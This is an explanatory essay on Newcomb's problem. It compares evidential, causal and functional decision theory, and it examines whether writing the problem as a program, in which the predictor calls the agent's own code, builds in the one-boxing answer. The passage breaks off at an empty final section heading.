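# Does Newcomb's problem change when the predictor runs the agent's code?

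## Newcomb's problem and its version as a program

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and a predictor with an excellent record has already either put $1,000,000 in it, if it expected you to take only that box, or left it empty, if it expected you to take both. You now either take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and you keep what you take. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed about it ever since, mostly because two plausible rules of choice lead to different answers.

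Some decision theorists write the problem as a short computer program in which the predictor forecasts the choice by running the chooser's own code. The puzzle can then look trivial, because anyone can run the program and see that a chooser that one-boxes gets $1,000,000 and a chooser that two-boxes gets $1,000. A defender of two-boxing may well suspect that the program leaves out part of the problem in Nozick's essay or adds something to it.

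### The boxes and the two arguments

In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Martin Gardner turned his *Scientific American* column over to Nozick, who restated the setup and answered readers' letters. Nozick's predictor is a "Being", which might be God or a graduate student from another planet who measures your brain state to check a theory of human psychology. The Being has correctly predicted your choices in many other situations, and many other people's choices in this one. You know the rules, the Being knows that you know them, and so on. The Being makes its prediction, then fills the second box or leaves it empty, and then you choose. If the Being expects you to base your choice on a random event, such as a coin flip, it leaves the second box empty.

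(Nozick just tells you here that the first box contains $1,000. David Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, describe that box as transparent, and the arguments run the same either way.)

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing starts from the Being's record of correct predictions. If you take both boxes, the Being has almost certainly predicted this and left the opaque box empty, so you get $1,000. If you take only the opaque box, the Being has almost certainly predicted that and put $1,000,000 in it, so you get $1,000,000.

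The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the Being has already either put the million in the box or left it out. In both columns of the table, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it does better in every state of the world, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing here.

Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that such a predictor cannot exist. Many of the one-boxers treated the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the Being. Nozick thought this too simple, because someone who accepts the dominance argument fully expects to walk away with $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is best.

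One way to challenge the dominance argument is to relabel the columns "the Being predicts correctly" and "the Being predicts incorrectly". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 in the first column and $1,001,000 in the second, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0, and neither choice is better in both columns. So perhaps dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the probabilities of the states don't depend on what you do. Under that rule it would fail for the original columns, since your choice is strong evidence about whether the million is there.

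Nozick had formulated this rule in his original essay and rejected it with a case about parentage. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards the scholarly life. T had no such gene. The man would somewhat rather become an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing academia would be evidence that he carries the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the man's choice changes his estimate of who his father was but not who his father was. On this view, dominance fails only where the act influences the state, and a statistical link between them is not enough.

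Nozick was careful about how far this carries over to the boxes. He said that nobody can settle a hard case by pointing to a similar easy one, because whatever makes the hard case hard might also change the right answer. Anyone who offers the parallel has to explain why one case is clearer than the other, and that explanation must not be a reason to decide them differently. He held one-boxers to the same requirement, including a reader who thought the problem "isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly".

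### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two arguments have since grown into two general theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what you should expect given that you perform it. Its formula takes each possible state S, multiplies the value of doing act A in that state by the probability of S given A, and adds up the results:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × value(A, S)

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, applies this to the boxes by writing R for the probability that the predictor is right, and he takes R to be the same for people who one-box and people who two-box. Then:

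V(one-box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = 1,000,000R

V(two-box) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000R > 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. At R = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The threshold is close to one half because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If it were only ten times as large, the threshold would be 0.55.

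A predictor with an accuracy just above 0.5005, barely better than a coin flip, is therefore enough to make a follower of EDT one-box, assuming each extra dollar is worth the same to them. But Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and he called it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be correct. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave, and notes that many philosophers set the accuracy at 90%.

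It assumes something about self-knowledge as well. R starts out as a frequency, which an outside observer could estimate from past episodes, whereas EDT needs *your* probability, given everything you know. You might know that you hated your decision theory course, or that you felt an initial pull towards one box. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that no such knowledge moves your estimate of the predictor's accuracy away from R, given either choice. Without that condition the calculation can come out differently. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that even EDT leads to two-boxing: your beliefs and desires caused both the prediction and your choice, so once you know them, the choice itself carries no further news about the prediction. Neal's answer is that Eells assumed all the participants to be rational, which breaks the condition. (If they all were, they would all choose alike,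 and prediction would be no feat.)

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause, and holds fixed everything that the act cannot cause. In the version that David Lewis published in 1981, you list the hypotheses K about how the things you care about do and don't depend causally on your act, and you weigh each one by its plain probability, without conditioning on the act:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × value(A, K)

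For the boxes there are two hypotheses that count, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Call the probability that it is full p. Then:

U(one-box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two-box) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the probability p that the million is there, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. If you are 90% sure that the million is there, two-boxing is worth $901,000 and one-boxing $900,000. If you are 1% sure, they are worth $11,000 and $10,000.

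Lewis's formulation is one of several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the approach to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to Lewis. Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability of a conditional, such as *if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing*. He reasoned that because your act doesn't cause the prediction, this conditional and *if I were to take both boxes, the prediction would have been one-boxing* are each exactly as probable as the statement that the predictor expected one-boxing. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Brian Skyrms and Lewis later formulated versions without the conditionals. Two-boxing is the rational choice under all these versions.

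The standard complaint against CDT is that one-boxers get rich and two-boxers don't. Causal decision theorists agree that this happens, but reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. They give the same reply even when the predictor is certain to be right. On their view, someone who one-boxes is then sure to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. They can also accept that a rational person who expected to face the problem would cultivate a disposition to one-box, so that the predictor would notice it, while holding that one-boxing is irrational when the person actually chooses.

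Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are analysing different situations because they assume different probabilistic relations between your choice and the prediction. Neal disagrees. On his reading, the relation they attribute to two-boxers makes the prediction statistically independent of the choice, which removes the predictive skill that defines the problem. A prediction can depend on your choice statistically without depending on it causally, so a causal decision theorist can accept the predictor's whole record and still two-box.

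### The problem in six lines

A *function* is a named piece of code that returns a result. A *call* is a place in a program where a function is run, written in most languages with brackets after the function's name, as in `agent()`. A program is *deterministic* if it always gives the same result on the same input, so its result can't depend on chance, the time or data saved from earlier runs.

Suppose the function `agent()` contains everything about how you decide, takes no input, and hands back either "one" or "both". Newcomb's problem then becomes a second function, `world()`, which uses the first:

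```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    opaque_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = agent()
    extra = 1000 if choice == "both" else 0
    return opaque_box + extra
```

The predictor runs the agent and stores the answer. It fills the opaque box if the answer was "one" and leaves it empty otherwise. The program then runs the agent again and treats this second answer as the actual choice. It adds the $1,000 if the agent takes both boxes, then returns the total.

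Since `agent()` is deterministic and takes no input, the two calls must give the same answer. An agent that returns "one" gets 1,000,000 + 0, and an agent that returns "both" gets 0 + 1,000. The other two outcomes in Nozick's table, $1,001,000 and $0, are impossible because they require the calls to give different answers. EDT's formula gives the same two numbers at R = 1, so its followers have no difficulty here. A follower of CDT wants to keep the contents of the box fixed while varying the choice, and so has to consider a run in which the first call returns "one" and the second returns "both", which cannot happen in this code.

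### Where the program came from

The program grew out of discussions on LessWrong, a forum whose members often call the predictor Omega. In April 2009, Vladimir Slepnev, under the screen name cousin_it (2009), tried to make the problem precise in *Formalizing Newcomb's* by asking how Omega works. The thread produced several mechanisms, including a "Simulator Omega", a "Terminating Omega" and a "Cheating Omega". One commenter concluded that the paradox vanishes under any concrete implementation.

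Wei Dai (2009) gave the general form later that year in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI that has access to its own source code S and receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data. Every program that calls S with input X receives the same output, so the AI can trace how a different output would change the rest of each program's run. Dai then treats the physical universe as a program P that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI finds all the places where P calls S with input X and picks the output that makes P run the way the AI most prefers. Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

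He also allowed for a program that never calls S but calls another function that always gives the same output as S. Choosing S's output still determines, by logic alone, what that program does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later named this kind of connection subjunctive dependence and built functional decision theory (FDT) on it. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Newcomb's Problem*, under theories of this family you should decide as though you were choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm.

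Dai's own worked example was a related puzzle, Counterfactual Mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100, and on tails it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on heads. Dai's program starts the AI with a balance of 100. With an accurate predictor, an AI that would pay ends up with 0 or 10,100, an average of 5,050, and an AI that would refuse keeps its 100 either way. The predictor is a separate function, `Omega_Predict`, whose code Dai leaves out. The AI has to inspect it to work out how accurate it is.

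Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem replaces the separate predictor with a call to the agent itself, so the agent has nothing to work out on that point. He published it in 2010 in his post *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. It has three lines under the function's name and numbers the actions 1 and 2. Slepnev claimed credit only for the specific formalization, and traced the ideas behind it through Vladimir Nesov and Dai to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. He stipulated that the world and the agent were both purely deterministic, and gave the agent the source code of both, so that "there's absolutely no uncertainty involved anywhere". He then asked for an `agent()` that would make `world()` return as much as possible in many different worlds, without knowing in advance what the world looks like. His answer was an agent that searches for mathematical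 proofs about what `world()` returns for each action it could take.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, took the setup seriously. Benson-Tilsen (2014) credits Slepnev with a precise model of updateless decision theory (UDT) for an agent in a deterministic, known universe. In a set of slides, Slepnev gives the requirements as two mathematical objects, a universe and an agent, where the universe's description contains the agent's. He also says that modelling human decision-making is not really a goal for him.

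### Three questions about the program

A critic could say that the program assumes CDT is wrong. Nozick's case for two-boxing relies on the contents of the box not depending on what you now do, but in the program the contents and the choice both come from `agent()`. However, `world()` only specifies what each kind of agent receives, not what causes what, and causal decision theorists never denied that one-boxers receive more. Neal goes further and argues that CDT itself leads to one-boxing when the predictor accurately simulates your thoughts, in which case the program would hardly count against CDT.

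The program version may not be the same problem as Nozick's. His Being measures brains by a method he leaves open and is almost certain to be right, whereas the two-call predictor cannot be wrong. Neal's first condition for a genuine Newcomb problem is that the participants be human, and he declines to consider a perfect predictor. Nozick's rule about parallel cases also applies here. Anyone who offers the program as a clearer version of the same problem has to explain why it is clearer without pointing to a difference that might also change the answer.

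The code has no line that tells the agent whether it is the first call or the second, and it does not specify how much a real chooser may know about their own code. It also leaves open what it means to say that a deterministic agent *could* have chosen otherwise, a point the philosopher Toby Ord raised in the comments on cousin_it's 2009 post. Ord takes "you could choose X" to mean that you would have chosen X if you had wanted to, and then asks how the world would have to differ for you to have wanted it. If your desires change by a small miracle just before the choice, the predictor could not have foreseen it, and you should two-box. If the change goes back to before the prediction, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you should one-box. Ord regards both readings as equally valid.

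## How one program supports different answers

Ord's two readings of "could" differ over how far back the imagined change begins, and the same difficulty arises with the six-line program. The simplest one-boxing agent consists of a single instruction to return "one", so `world()` always returns 1,000,000. No run of the program shows what this agent would have received by taking both boxes, because it takes one box in every run. To get an answer, you have to change something and run the changed program, and there is more than one place to make the change.

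### Changing a call or changing the function

One place is the second call. You leave the first call as it is and overwrite the second with a value of your own. That value is a *parameter*, something you supply from outside each time you run the function:

```
def change_act(act):
    prediction = agent()
    opaque_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = act
    extra = 1000 if choice == "both" else 0
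    return opaque_box + extra
```

If `agent()` returns "one", then `change_act("one")` gives 1,000,000 and `change_act("both")` gives 1,001,000. If `agent()` returns "both", the results are 0 and 1,000. Two-boxing therefore gains $1,000 whatever the first call returns. This is CDT's calculation, with the first call representing the box that the predictor has already filled.

The other place is the function `agent()` itself. If you change what the function returns, both calls change together:

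```
def change_function(answer):
    prediction = answer
    opaque_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = answer
    extra = 1000 if choice == "both" else 0
    return opaque_box + extra
```

Now "one" gives 1,000,000 and "both" gives 1,000, whichever agent you started with. Under FDT and UDT, you interpret the program this way because you are choosing the output of a function, and that output appears wherever something runs the function.

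Given the answer that `agent()` actually returns, both edited programs return the same result as `world()`. They differ only on the answer that `agent()` doesn't return, which is the one you were asking about.

Running `world()` again with a two-boxing agent doesn't settle the matter. It returns 1,000, which matches `change_function`, but a causal decision theorist will reply that this compares two agents who found different amounts in the box, when the question was about two acts open to one agent. Everyone agrees about the output of `world()`, so it can't show which description is right.

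### Keeping only some of the runs

EDT leaves the program unchanged. Suppose you don't know your own code, and you think it 70% likely to return "one". In 100 runs of `world()`, you would expect 70 with a one-boxing agent and 30 with a two-boxing agent. To evaluate two-boxing, you average only the 30 two-boxing runs, which each returned 1,000. To evaluate one-boxing, you average only the other 70, which gives 1,000,000.

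The 70 and the 30 don't affect these averages unless one of them is zero. If you are certain that your code returns "one", all 100 runs are one-boxing runs, and there are no two-boxing runs to average. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) define EDT to ignore any act with probability zero. An agent that starts out certain it will two-box therefore two-boxes, however good the predictor is, and they count this against EDT. The two edits avoid this problem because you can overwrite a call or a function even when you know exactly what it returns.

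So the editing operations need a decision about what to change, and EDT's operation needs some uncertainty about the agent. The code supplies neither.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares use a pair of calculators to explain why someone would change both calls, even though the first happened before the choice. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, and they may differ completely in design, but if you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviours *subjunctively depend* on that function. An accurate predictor contains some representation of the agent's decision procedure (a mental model, notes on paper or a simulation), so the prediction and the act depend on the same function, just as the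 two displays depend on the same sum.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever the Paris calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, since a different display would have led to a different note. The Paris and Tokyo displays also depend on a common function, but neither display affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the shared history of calculators on Earth doesn't explain this agreement, because two calculators at opposite ends of the universe, one human and one alien, would agree just as well.

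A mere correlation is weaker. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

A harder case than coincidence comes from Yudkowsky's (2010) *Timeless Decision Theory*, which set out FDT's forerunner. In this case, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study finds that a gene, CGTA, makes people prone to abscesses and fond of gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. (The studies are slightly inconsistent, since 90% is higher than either rate for chewers in the second, but the argument doesn't depend on that.) Chewing gum is evidence that you carry the gene, but it lowers your risk of dying whether or not you do.

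EDT's operation selects the people who chew. Most of them die, so EDT recommends not chewing, at least if you can't already tell whether you have the gene. FDT's operation, changing the function, gives the opposite advice. In a program for this case, the line that sets the gene would not call `agent()`, so changing the answer from `agent()` would not change the gene. If half the population carries the gene, the risk of death is 48.5% when `agent()` returns "chew" and 55% when it returns "don't chew". FDT therefore agrees with CDT about the gum, although it agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem.

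Yudkowsky argues for treating the two cases differently by asking what a causal decision theorist would irrevocably commit to in advance if they could. Before the predictor examines them, a follower of CDT has good reason to commit to one-boxing, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. They have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because that wouldn't change the gene. This shows that the cases differ, but not that someone who never committed to one-boxing should one-box.

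Yudkowsky and Soares put all three theories in one notation, which lines up with the three operations on the program. Write V for the payoff, E for its expected value and ACT for what the agent physically does. Each theory picks the act *a* with the highest value of its own formula:

EDT: E(V | ACT = a)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a))

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

The bar in the first formula means "given that", which corresponds to discarding runs. The *do* in the second formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets a variable to a value, recomputes everything downstream of it in a causal graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. In the program, this corresponds to overwriting the second call. The third formula uses the agent's probabilities P and its graph G, and applies *do* to a variable for the output of the decision function itself. The physical act and the prediction are both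 downstream of that variable.

The paper's predictor is right 99% of the time. A line that flips the prediction in one run out of a hundred would give the program the same accuracy. For both EDT and FDT, one-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (The paper prints $999,000 in the EDT case, evidently a slip.) For CDT, two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more, whatever the chance that the box is full.

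Yudkowsky and Soares also borrow the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between a type and its tokens, such as a word and its separate appearances on a page. CDT intervenes on a token, this particular act, while FDT intervenes on the type. In the program, the function is the type and each call is a token. This distinction helps with the worry that FDT requires you to reach back in time to fill the box. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares denies that he can personally control the past. He writes that the box is full because "The Algorithm one-boxes", and that he is not the instance of the algorithm that the predictor looked at. Similarly, the second call in the program does not affect the first, and both return what the function returns.

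To do this, FDT has to reason about impossibilities. If a function returns "one" on some input, it does so as a matter of logic, so supposing that it returned "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They consider avoiding the problem by asking what would happen if you used some other function, f, in place of your real one, d. But the predictor modelled d, so if you replace d with f only in yourself, the contents of the box still depend on d, and this is just `change_act` again. To keep the link between your choice and the prediction, you have to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as though d behaved like f, which is another impossible supposition.

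FDT also doesn't get its graph from the program. In the paper, it has to be given a graph that already records which things depend on the decision function, much as CDT needs a graph of causes. Pearl had worked out how to learn causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no equivalent for theirs, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. So when FDT one-boxes in the two-call program, its answer depends on both the code and a graph in which one function feeds both calls, which the code makes very natural but doesn't supply.

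### A program with one call

The two calls always agree, so the second looks like a waste of computing time. A programmer tidying up the code might call `agent()` once, store the result and use it twice:

```
def world_once():
    choice = agent()
    opaque_box = 1000000 if choice == "one" else 0
    extra = 1000 if choice == "both" else 0
    return opaque_box + extra
```

For every deterministic agent, `world_once()` returns exactly what `world()` returns, but the operations no longer give different answers. A single call now determines the box's contents and the choice. If you overwrite that call with "both", the box is empty and the total is 1,000; if you overwrite it with "one", the total is 1,000,000. CDT one-boxes here by its own rule, because the contents of the box are an effect of the act.

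This program describes a different story, in which the agent moves first and someone then fills the box according to what the agent did. As Yudkowsky notes in discussing a related puzzle, that story is uncontroversial, and any decision theorist would take only the opaque box. It is close to a version in which the human moves first and openly. A reader told Nozick that this version was the same as Newcomb's problem, but Nozick did not accept that.

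You can instead read `choice` as a disposition that the predictor scanned, with the real act happening later, in the line that computes `extra`. Then you could overwrite the value in that line only, and CDT would two-box again. This reading is legitimate, but it restores the second event that was removed when the program was simplified to store one result. As long as that single result is the act, the way the program is written already determines that CDT one-boxes.

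### Copies under other names

The two-call program itself can lead towards the same result. The discussion under *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a forum post that tries to define CDT for agents inside programs, describes a procedure in which the agent works through the world program, spending a limited number of steps on each function. When a function takes too long, the agent replaces its result with an unknown, such as x. Its own function always takes too long, since evaluating it would mean evaluating the agent evaluating it, and so on. The payoff becomes a formula in these unknowns, one of which is the agent's own output. The agent picks the value for its output that gives the best expected payoff, while holding its beliefs about the other unknowns fixed.

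In the two-call program, both calls are to the agent's own function, so they share one unknown, x. The payoff is 1,000,000 if x is "one" and 1,000 if x is "both", so this version of CDT one-boxes.

A commenter objected that CDT should treat one of the calls as itself and the other as part of the world, and asked whether it was supposed to pick one at random. The reply was that two calls to the same function do leave an agent uncertain which call it is, and that even under CDT the agent then influences both. To model two separate decision-makers properly, you need a second function with a different name and the same code. The commenter agreed.

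`change_act` assumes that the second call is you. Only the variable names, `prediction` and `choice`, suggest this, and the program runs exactly the same if you rename them `x` and `y`.

A month after Slepnev's post, Vladimir_Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, had already given the predictor a function of its own. With the actions renamed to match the program above, his version is:

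```
def world_copies():
    prediction = agent2()
    opaque_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = agent()
    extra = 1000 if choice == "both" else 0
    return opaque_box + extra
```

Here `agent2()` always returns the same answer as `agent()`, but its code could be a copy or completely different.

If you now replace `agent()` wherever the name appears, you change only the choice, so the prediction stays the same and two-boxing gains $1,000, as in the CDT reading. Someone who follows FDT's recipe by searching the text for calls to `agent()` therefore ends up two-boxing. When a reader called Drahflow asked Vladimir_Nesov what was wrong with simulating the world with a constant in place of each call, Nesov pointed to this program.

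To recover the million, the agent has to establish that `agent2()` and `agent()` return the same thing. Then, if `agent()` returns "one", so does `agent2()`, the opaque box holds 1,000,000, the extra is 0, and the total is 1,000,000. If `agent()` returns "both", so does `agent2()`, the opaque box is empty, the extra is 1,000, and the total is 1,000. Vladimir_Nesov calls a pair of conclusions like this a moral argument, because proving it justifies the agent in returning "one". Dai's proposal in *Towards a New Decision Theory* also covered equivalent functions, but he left recognising their effects to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called the handling of such mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

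Proof matters here because logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its first half is false. So for an agent that returns "one", the statement "if `agent()` returns 'both', then `world_copies()` returns 1,001,000" is true, and it would also be true with 1,000 or any other number. A commenter on *What a reduction of "could" could look like* gave an example of an agent that chooses badly because of this. The world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but the agent believes that action 1 would pay 1 and action 2 would pay 5. It picks action 2 and gets 5, which makes both beliefs true when read as if-then statements.

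Slepnev's agent acts only on if-then statements that it can *prove*, and he argued that false "if" parts do no harm. Suppose the agent could derive a contradiction from "`agent()` returns 'both'". A contradiction implies anything, so the agent could prove that two-boxing pays some absurdly large sum. It would then two-box, which would make the "if" part true, so arithmetic itself would contain a contradiction. If arithmetic is consistent, this doesn't happen.

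When the agent one-boxes, two facts about the code are true: `agent2()` returns "one", and `agent2()` returns whatever `agent()` returns. If you then suppose that `agent()` returns "both", you have to give up one of these facts. CDT keeps the first, which makes two-boxing pay $1,001,000, while FDT keeps the second, which makes it pay $1,000. Slepnev's agent ends up with the second because it can't prove the first in time. If it could, it would prove that two-boxing pays more and would two-box. `agent2()` would then return "both" as well, so the agent would have proved something false.

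For an agent built differently, the result may depend on which fact it learns first. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* proposes splitting an agent into a Simulator, which runs functions to see what they return, and a Correlator, which compares their source code and looks for proofs that they match. In this scheme, a CDT agent has no Correlator. The post suggests giving the Simulator and Correlator a little effort each at first, so that an agent facing a weaker predictor notices that the functions match before it works out what the predictor did. But a commenter pointed out that, without further axioms, running functions and comparing their code can't show that `f() + g()` equals `g() + f()`.

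A comment under Slepnev's post extends this separation. The world program calls `agent1()` to predict and `agent2()` to act, and the agent knows its own code in a third form, `agent3()`. Because `agent3()` does not appear in the world program, any control the agent has must come from proofs. What it should return depends on which equalities it has proved. In the table, B is the unknown amount in the opaque box and T is the unknown extra from the transparent one.

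| What the agent has proved | Payoff if `agent3()` returns "one" | Payoff if `agent3()` returns "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B + T | B + T |
| Only that `agent2()` matches it | B | B + 1,000 |
| Only that `agent1()` matches it | 1,000,000 + T | T |
| That both match it | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The second row is CDT's position, and even that row requires a proof. An agent that has proved nothing has no reason to prefer either answer, and one that has proved only that it matches `agent1()` should return "one". In the two-call program, CDT links the decision to the act without a proof, because the code uses the same name for the agent and for whatever carries out its choice.

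### Which programs build in an answer

A program builds in an answer if, once you have identified the act, every way of changing it settles how the options rank. The table below shows the results of applying the three operations to each program. Each amount is the advantage of the better option.

| Program | Change the acting call | Change `agent()` wherever that name appears | Keep only runs with the given act |
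|---|---|---|---|
| One call | One-box, by $999,000 | One-box, by $999,000 | One-box, by $999,000 |
| Two calls | Two-box, by $1,000 | One-box, by $999,000 | One-box, by $999,000 |
| Separate copies | Two-box, by $1,000 | Two-box, by $1,000 | One-box, by $999,000 |

(The last column assumes that you give both acts some probability and believe that the copies match.)

Only the one-call program builds in an answer, because it has no event that could represent a prediction made before the act. In the two-call program, the prediction and the act agree in every run, but it remains open whether you should hold the first call fixed while you vary the second. The separate-copies program leaves more open, because you first have to discover that the calls agree. A causal decision theorist can accept that they agree in every actual run and still refuse to assume that they would agree in the run that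 doesn't happen. Whether the two-call program begs the question against that refusal is also disputed.

A program can also build in the opposite answer. `change_act` is itself a complete program, and if the problem were stated as that program and you were asked to choose the best value of `act`, two-boxing would earn $1,000 more than one-boxing for every possible `agent()`. Vladimir_Nesov warned about a version in which `agent2()` makes the prediction and the agent's decision is passed in as a parameter. This makes it easy to treat the parameter as your only influence on the outcome and overlook your influence through the prediction, which matters just as much. He suggests replacing the parameter with the call to the agent, which gives `world_copies()` again, and then working out from scratch what depends on what.

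## Whether the program assumes what causal decision theorists deny

An argument begs the question when one of its premises would convince only someone who already accepts the conclusion. For example, "Two-boxing is irrational, because a rational person would leave the $1,000 behind" begs the question because nobody who favors taking both boxes would accept that premise.

A program makes no claims, so on its own it can't beg the question. But people do show the two-call program to two-boxers to change their minds, and the two-boxers can complain that whoever wrote it had settled the matter beforehand. Spelled out, the complaint runs like this:

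1. In the program, one function produces both the prediction and the act.
2. When one function produces two things, you have to vary them together when you ask what a different choice would bring.
3. Causal decision theorists deny this. They hold the prediction fixed and vary only the act.
4. So posing Newcomb's problem as this program assumes that CDT is false.

### One function behind both outputs

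`world()` uses a single function to produce both the prediction and the act, and a causal decision theorist has no reason to deny this. The code of `agent()` makes the first call return its answer and later makes the second call return the same one. Causal decision theorists would call the code a common cause of both, like the gene in Yudkowsky's chewing-gum example. They already hold that your act doesn't alter its own causes, so it doesn't alter the other effects of those causes.

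"One function" can also have a looser meaning. In mathematics, a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever code produces it. `agent()` takes no input, so this definition identifies it by its output alone. A one-boxing agent then counts as the same function as a slip of paper with "one" written on it. If everything that shared a function in this sense had to vary together, your choice would control every slip of paper that happened to match it.

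### When matching outputs vary together

Defenders of FDT and its relatives also deny that knowing two choices match is enough to justify cooperating. Yudkowsky gave a counterexample in the discussion under Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, a LessWrong post about FDT's forerunner. Suppose Omega tells you that you make the same choice as Agent X in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Agent X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, which Omega simply compared with your choice. You would then have no reason to cooperate, because the paper would still read "Defect" if you did. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that once you know the choices match, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and the reason for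 the match is irrelevant.

Yudkowsky tentatively proposed that you may treat two pieces of code as varying together if you can tell from studying them that they return the same answer, before you know what that answer is. The rule excludes cases where you know they match only because someone ran both and compared the results. By this rule the two calls in `world()` vary together, since you can see that they agree without running anything. Yudkowsky admitted that the proposal looked a bit ad hoc.

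He needed a rule like this because of the puzzle in Drescher's post. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky had written that an agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation, along with every other computation that depends on it. Drescher asked what "depends" meant. Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on yours if supposing different outputs for yours lets you infer new facts about D's output, given what you don't yet know.

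Drescher's puzzle uses two transparent boxes. In the usual transparent version, the predictor puts the million in the large box only if you would take that box alone on seeing it full. Drescher's predictor has an infallible simulator, which finds out whether you would one-box on seeing the million, and a second module, which checks whether a digit at some extremely distant position in pi is zero. You know the position but can't calculate the digit, so you give it a one in ten chance of being zero. The predictor fills the large box if you would one-box or the digit is zero, but not both. You see the million in the large box.

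If you now two-box, the simulator must have found that you would, and since the box is full anyway, the digit must be zero. If you one-box, the simulator must have found that instead, and since the box is full, the digit can't be zero. So by Yudkowsky's definition, a digit of pi depends on your choice. According to the theory, if you wanted that digit to be zero badly enough, you should two-box to make it zero.

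Drescher considered this plainly wrong, and asked readers to imagine many trials, each with a different chooser and position. The digit is zero for about a tenth of the one-boxers and about a tenth of the two-boxers. But 90% of the one-boxers get the million, compared with 10% of the two-boxers.

Anyone who wants the prediction to vary with the choice therefore needs a rule that still holds pi fixed. Yudkowsky suggested treating facts you learn by mathematical reasoning differently from facts you learn by observation, such as the sight of a full box. Drescher replied that the two are hard to separate. If you see from an automatic theorem prover's output that a conjecture is true, you have made an observation, but you have presumably also learned the fact by mathematical reasoning, which the computer did for you.

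Yudkowsky openly worked backwards from the answer he wanted. He wrote that "we know the behavior we want the TDT calculation to exhibit" and asked whether some principled set-up would produce it. This is a normal way to test a theory on cases where everyone agrees, as they do that your choice doesn't control pi. But it can't settle Newcomb's problem, where people disagree about which behaviour to want. So a two-boxer can reasonably refuse to accept that outputs of one function must vary together, at least until someone gives a reason for the claim other than its verdict.

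What a causal decision theorist denies is also fairly narrow: only that the first call *would have* returned "both" if you, at the second call, had taken both boxes. (This takes for granted that you are the second call. Causal decision theorists who think they might be the first are in a different position.)

### The exchange over Dai's program

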